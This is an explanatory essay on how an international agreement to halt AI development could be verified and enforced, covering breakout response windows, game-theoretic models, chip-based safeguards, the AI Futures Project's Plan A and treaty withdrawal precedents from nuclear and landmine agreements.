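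The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to limit what inspections expose. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, and the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Requesting one amounts to an accusation, which is a serious diplomatic step and embarrasses the government that made it if inspectors find nothing. Routine inspections of all sites above a certain size, or of sites chosen at random, would not require any government to accuse another.

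A country that halts AI development alone has no treaty partner to send inspectors, but it can invite foreign experts, as South Africa did, and promise in law not to censor their findings. A new government would find this easiest in its first months, before its agencies have secret AI projects to protect.

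## How long an agreement to halt AI can hold

A breakout is a secret or sudden return to AI development by a party that had agreed to stop. Detecting one helps only if the other parties still have time to act before it becomes decisive. That time is called the response window.

Diplomats already think this way about nuclear weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that the country would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by 2024 American officials put the time at one or two weeks.

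Iran had to exceed the deal's limits to shorten the window. Under a halt to AI, the window could shorten even if everyone complied, because factories would keep making chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how fast this might happen.

### A leader and a follower

In the main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both pause when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field.

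The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion slows as the follower draws closer, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months, where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan sets *δ* at about 10.6 per cent. Diffusion then supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, and a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

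If the example is roughly right, the leader could pause alone for up to a year and still be ahead. This weakens a common objection to stopping first. The Center for American Progress quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

A joint pause can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. In the simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for a year, and 7 per cent if both pause for two years. These figures hold only if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country also completes its programme, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent.

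### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that breaks out later therefore starts from the same distance behind, but with more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it broke out after a year, and 5.74 months if it broke out after two.

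A fixed standard for inspections can fail for this reason. Suppose the parties agree that inspectors must detect any breakout within a year, which is just fast enough on the first day of the agreement. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

### What each side would pay for inspections

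In the model, each country values keeping the pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0, a successful breakout at 3.2, and waiting while the other side breaks out at 0.6. With these values, both countries race unless inspections deter them.

Inspectors find evidence of a breakout at random, on average *m* times a month. A country that cheats gets *B*, the value of a successful breakout, if nobody catches it within the response window *w*. If somebody does, the other side restarts and both get *F*, the value of a race. Keeping the pause is worth *K*. Cheating doesn't pay if

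*m* ≥ ln[(*B* − *F*) / (*K* − *F*)] / *w*

Each country also has to prefer paying for the inspections to having no agreement. If a unit of monitoring costs each of them *u*, that requires

*m* ≤ (*K* − *F*) / *u*

Both conditions can hold only if the window is long enough:

*w* ≥ *u* × ln[(*B* − *F*) / (*K* − *F*)] / (*K* − *F*)

With *u* set at 27, the shortest workable window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but their cost would leave each country with 0.70, less than it would get from racing.

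| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month after an alarm | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. The figure for cheaper monitoring is the end of the range the model covers. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so a party that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

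At the start, inspectors also need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time to deter one, because a country loses more if it is caught than it gains if it succeeds. This might not reassure a government, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either side would pay for.

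### How far to trust the dates

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. The cost of monitoring and the 12-month window for answering a breakout by the leader are also assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The month in which the agreement fails depends much more on these choices than does the finding that the window shrinks while compute grows.

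How long the agreement can hold depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe in a race. The payoffs above assume a 40 per cent chance, but the simulations put it at 80 per cent. At that level, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of inspection deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is only 28 per cent, avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

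The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. The window therefore matters as much as it does in the model only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because it allows a crippling cyberattack.

### Equal rivals

The closer the rivals are, the sooner the follower can catch up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

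If the two are equal in capability as well, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. The question is then how large a lead would be decisive. If it would take Δ months of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold until month

*d* = (1/*γ*) × ln[(e^(*γ*Δ) − 1) / (e^(*γw*) − 1)]

where *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity and *w* is now the shortest workable window, 6.89 months. A decisive lead of six months rules out any agreement. One of 12 months lets it last until month 12.4, and one of 18 months until month 22.8.

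An agreement also fails sooner when the two sides have unequal prospects in a race. If the leader expects to win 60 per cent of the control at stake, instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause and the agreement fails in month 2.9. Offering the follower something extra, such as access to existing models, might make the agreement last longer.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends a pause much longer than 19 months. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They raise the permitted level of AI together during the early 2030s, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

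Each side would declare its chips and let the other inspect them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the forecasters think the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Developers would also publish what they do in their research data centres as they do it.

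Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the plan in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his colleagues give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example can last. The two aren't directly comparable, because Plan A pauses at a much higher level of capability and expects compute to grow more slowly by then, by a factor of between about 1.25 and 2 a year. In Gan's example it quadruples every year. Putting slower growth into the formula for equal rivals, with a decisive lead of 12 months, gives these results:

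| Growth of compute in a year | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months |
| 2 times | 22 months |
| 1.6 times | 32 months |
| 1.25 times | 60 months |

On this calculation, a five-year pause is possible only if compute grows at the slowest rate the plan expects. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the parties still have a 12-month window when the pause begins, after years of rapid construction. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The forecasters think each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If such a burst would take a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

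Plan A would also make the rivals more alike. China would get access to all published research, and its compute would rise from about a tenth of America's to more than half. These changes may be what persuades China to sign, but in Gan's model they also shorten the agreement.

### Would anyone punish a breakout?

The forecasters know that compute would accumulate under their plan, so they propose "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in a country such as Canada. Chips would also need regular codes from the rival government to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy what the other had built since signing, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

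Davidson doubts that a government could detect a breach and destroy the cheat's data centres quickly enough, but he worries more that it would choose not to. The fear of retaliation that stops a state from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop it from punishing a breakout, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. The punishing state would also have to wreck the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s might be most of the economy. The cheat could already have copied its new models elsewhere.

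Kokotajlo replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that governments should have a lot to lose by acting against one another's data centres, because otherwise they would threaten to do so over trade disputes. He said they would accept the loss to stop something worse, such as a rival about to take over the world, and use ordinary diplomatic pressure for lesser breaches. But he conceded that a new president might announce that American companies had found a safe route to superintelligence, and that other governments might be too unsure of the danger to act. He thought this would still be better than today's race, because everyone would have had years to study the risks.

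A rival will probably be unsure whether a breach is dangerous, because a country that cheats can always argue that its work is safe. Threats of smaller penalties would be more credible. If a country's chips need codes from its rival to run, the rival could withhold the codes for a tenth of the chips for a month, then increase the penalty if the work continued. Davidson suggests letting AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both countries' economies.

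In Gan's model, the injured party responds more mildly, by restarting its own research. This response is easier to believe because, in the main example, restarting is in that party's own interest. But it works only if the party can still catch up, so it is weakest where Davidson expects breakouts to take days.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Under inspection alone, every party keeps chips that it can use for forbidden work as soon as a deal collapses. This is the main reason to think verification without enforcement is unstable. Scher and Thiergart say verification and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times as long, but their report does not cover enforcement.

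Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in safeguards, compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only report what they are doing. In the other, they refuse to do forbidden work. An agreement is stable in their model if

*V* × (1 − *D*) × *S* < 1

where *V* is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *D* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *S* is the chance that the first to cheat wins. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk is 10 per cent, nobody gains by cheating unless it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. The result depends heavily on the prize. If winning were worth five times as much, a state with only an even chance would cheat unless it put the risk of catastrophe above 60 per cent.

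Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement to be more stable if chips only report forbidden work than if they block it. If chips block it, a state that secretly got around the restrictions could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked. With reporting, the rival can respond as soon as it learns of the breach. Aarne and Petrie also say that the prospect of a sudden, dangerous race would itself discourage cheating.

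They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025. By Davidson's figures, the world would be almost exactly like that by 2040. So reporting may be enough in the first years of a halt, but later years may require chips that block prohibited computations, unless the parties have stopped the stock of compute from growing.

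### Stopping the growth of compute

The time limit Gan describes exists because compute keeps growing. If the parties capped chip production at the rate needed to replace worn-out chips, a follower that broke the agreement in the fifth year would have no more compute than in the first. Davidson leans towards starting with this cap and letting developers improve their methods slowly. The parties could build more data centres later if that proved safer, but persuading anyone to destroy valuable data centres would be very hard.

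Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative but gave reasons for preferring Plan A. Nobody can uninvent a better training method. New methods may also break existing safety techniques, while larger versions of familiar models are easier to understand. And some safe designs may need ten times as much compute as unsafe ones, so they would be practical only if compute were plentiful.

If research continued, a cap on compute would slow progress toward dangerous AI but not stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as an amount of compute; the policy stops working once dangerous AI can be built with that amount or less. If better methods cut the compute needed to a tenth, the 16 unmonitored chips that the draft treaty allows would do in about ten weeks what now takes them two years. Such improvements matter more the longer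 a halt must last, and Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, expect that superintelligence may have to wait for decades.

Kokotajlo has a good reply to those who would give up on verification for this reason. If a secret project with a small share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big developers could do so in a few months. Anyone who thinks a halt is impossible to police should therefore be even more worried about the current race.

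### Leaving the agreement openly

A government whose aims have changed can also leave without cheating, since most arms treaties allow withdrawal. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and many later treaties copied the idea.

Open withdrawal is less dangerous to the other parties than a breakout. If inspectors stay until the notice period ends and everyone may restart on the same day, the departing state gains no head start. In Gan's example, it would get 1.0, the value of a race, instead of the 3.2 it might get by cheating. But a notice period restrains only a government that respects it. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, because it had served all but one day of the three-month notice during an attempt to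 leave in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006.

In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They feared Russia, which had never joined. Their withdrawals took effect six months later, between December 2025 and February 2026. Under the treaty, a state at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine could not leave as they did. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for that.

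The landmine treaty's rule against leaving during a war was meant to keep members in when they were most tempted to withdraw. It didn't hold Ukraine, and it gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave before a war began. An AI treaty that forbade withdrawal in an emergency might likewise prompt members to leave at the first sign of one. The landmine case also shows that a powerful state outside a treaty can drive out the members most exposed to it.

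**The nuclear test moratorium.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty, inspections or notice period. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce it first. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, which it must have been preparing while the talks continued.

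The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but it took until April 1962 to begin a major series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy rejected another informal moratorium, arguing that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen. A country that halts AI would face the same difficulty, since its researchers would move to other work. In Gan's example, each month a country needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. The three countries still went on to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

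New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no formal agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

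New START's limits lapsed without anyone having to withdraw. An AI agreement could instead continue unless a party gave notice. Aarne and Petrie identify a similar choice for chips whose permissions expire every few months. If renewal requires everyone's consent, any one government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. They suggest letting some of the parties extend the existing rules while the disagreement continues.

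### What exit terms do to trust

A treaty that is easier to leave is less risky to join. Rosendorff and Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that escape clauses help governments reach trade agreements when they are unsure what pressures they will face at home, provided that using the clause carries a penalty. A government that doubts whether AI is dangerous might sign a halt that it can leave in six months but refuse one that binds it for twenty years.

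An AI treaty that is easy to leave gives its members less reason to dismantle anything. They will want to keep their research teams together and their chips ready, which also makes a breakout faster. One compromise is to allow withdrawal but make it slow and penalize it. The notice period could be at least as long as the response window, inspectors could stay throughout, and a departing state could forfeit any chips it had deposited abroad.

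The parties could also agree to a series of short pauses. In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead even if inspectors miss a breakout, as long as it restarts on schedule before the follower could catch up. This limits the first pause to just under 12 months and a second, starting when the first ends, to under 8.6 months. Each renewal would have to be shorter than the last if compute kept growing, and a new government could refuse any of them.

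Short terms also force the parties to decide repeatedly whether the reasons for the halt still apply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear which conditions should decide when the limits relax. If a treaty doesn't specify them, a government that wants to resume can claim that the halt has achieved its purpose, and the others will have no agreed test for disputing this.
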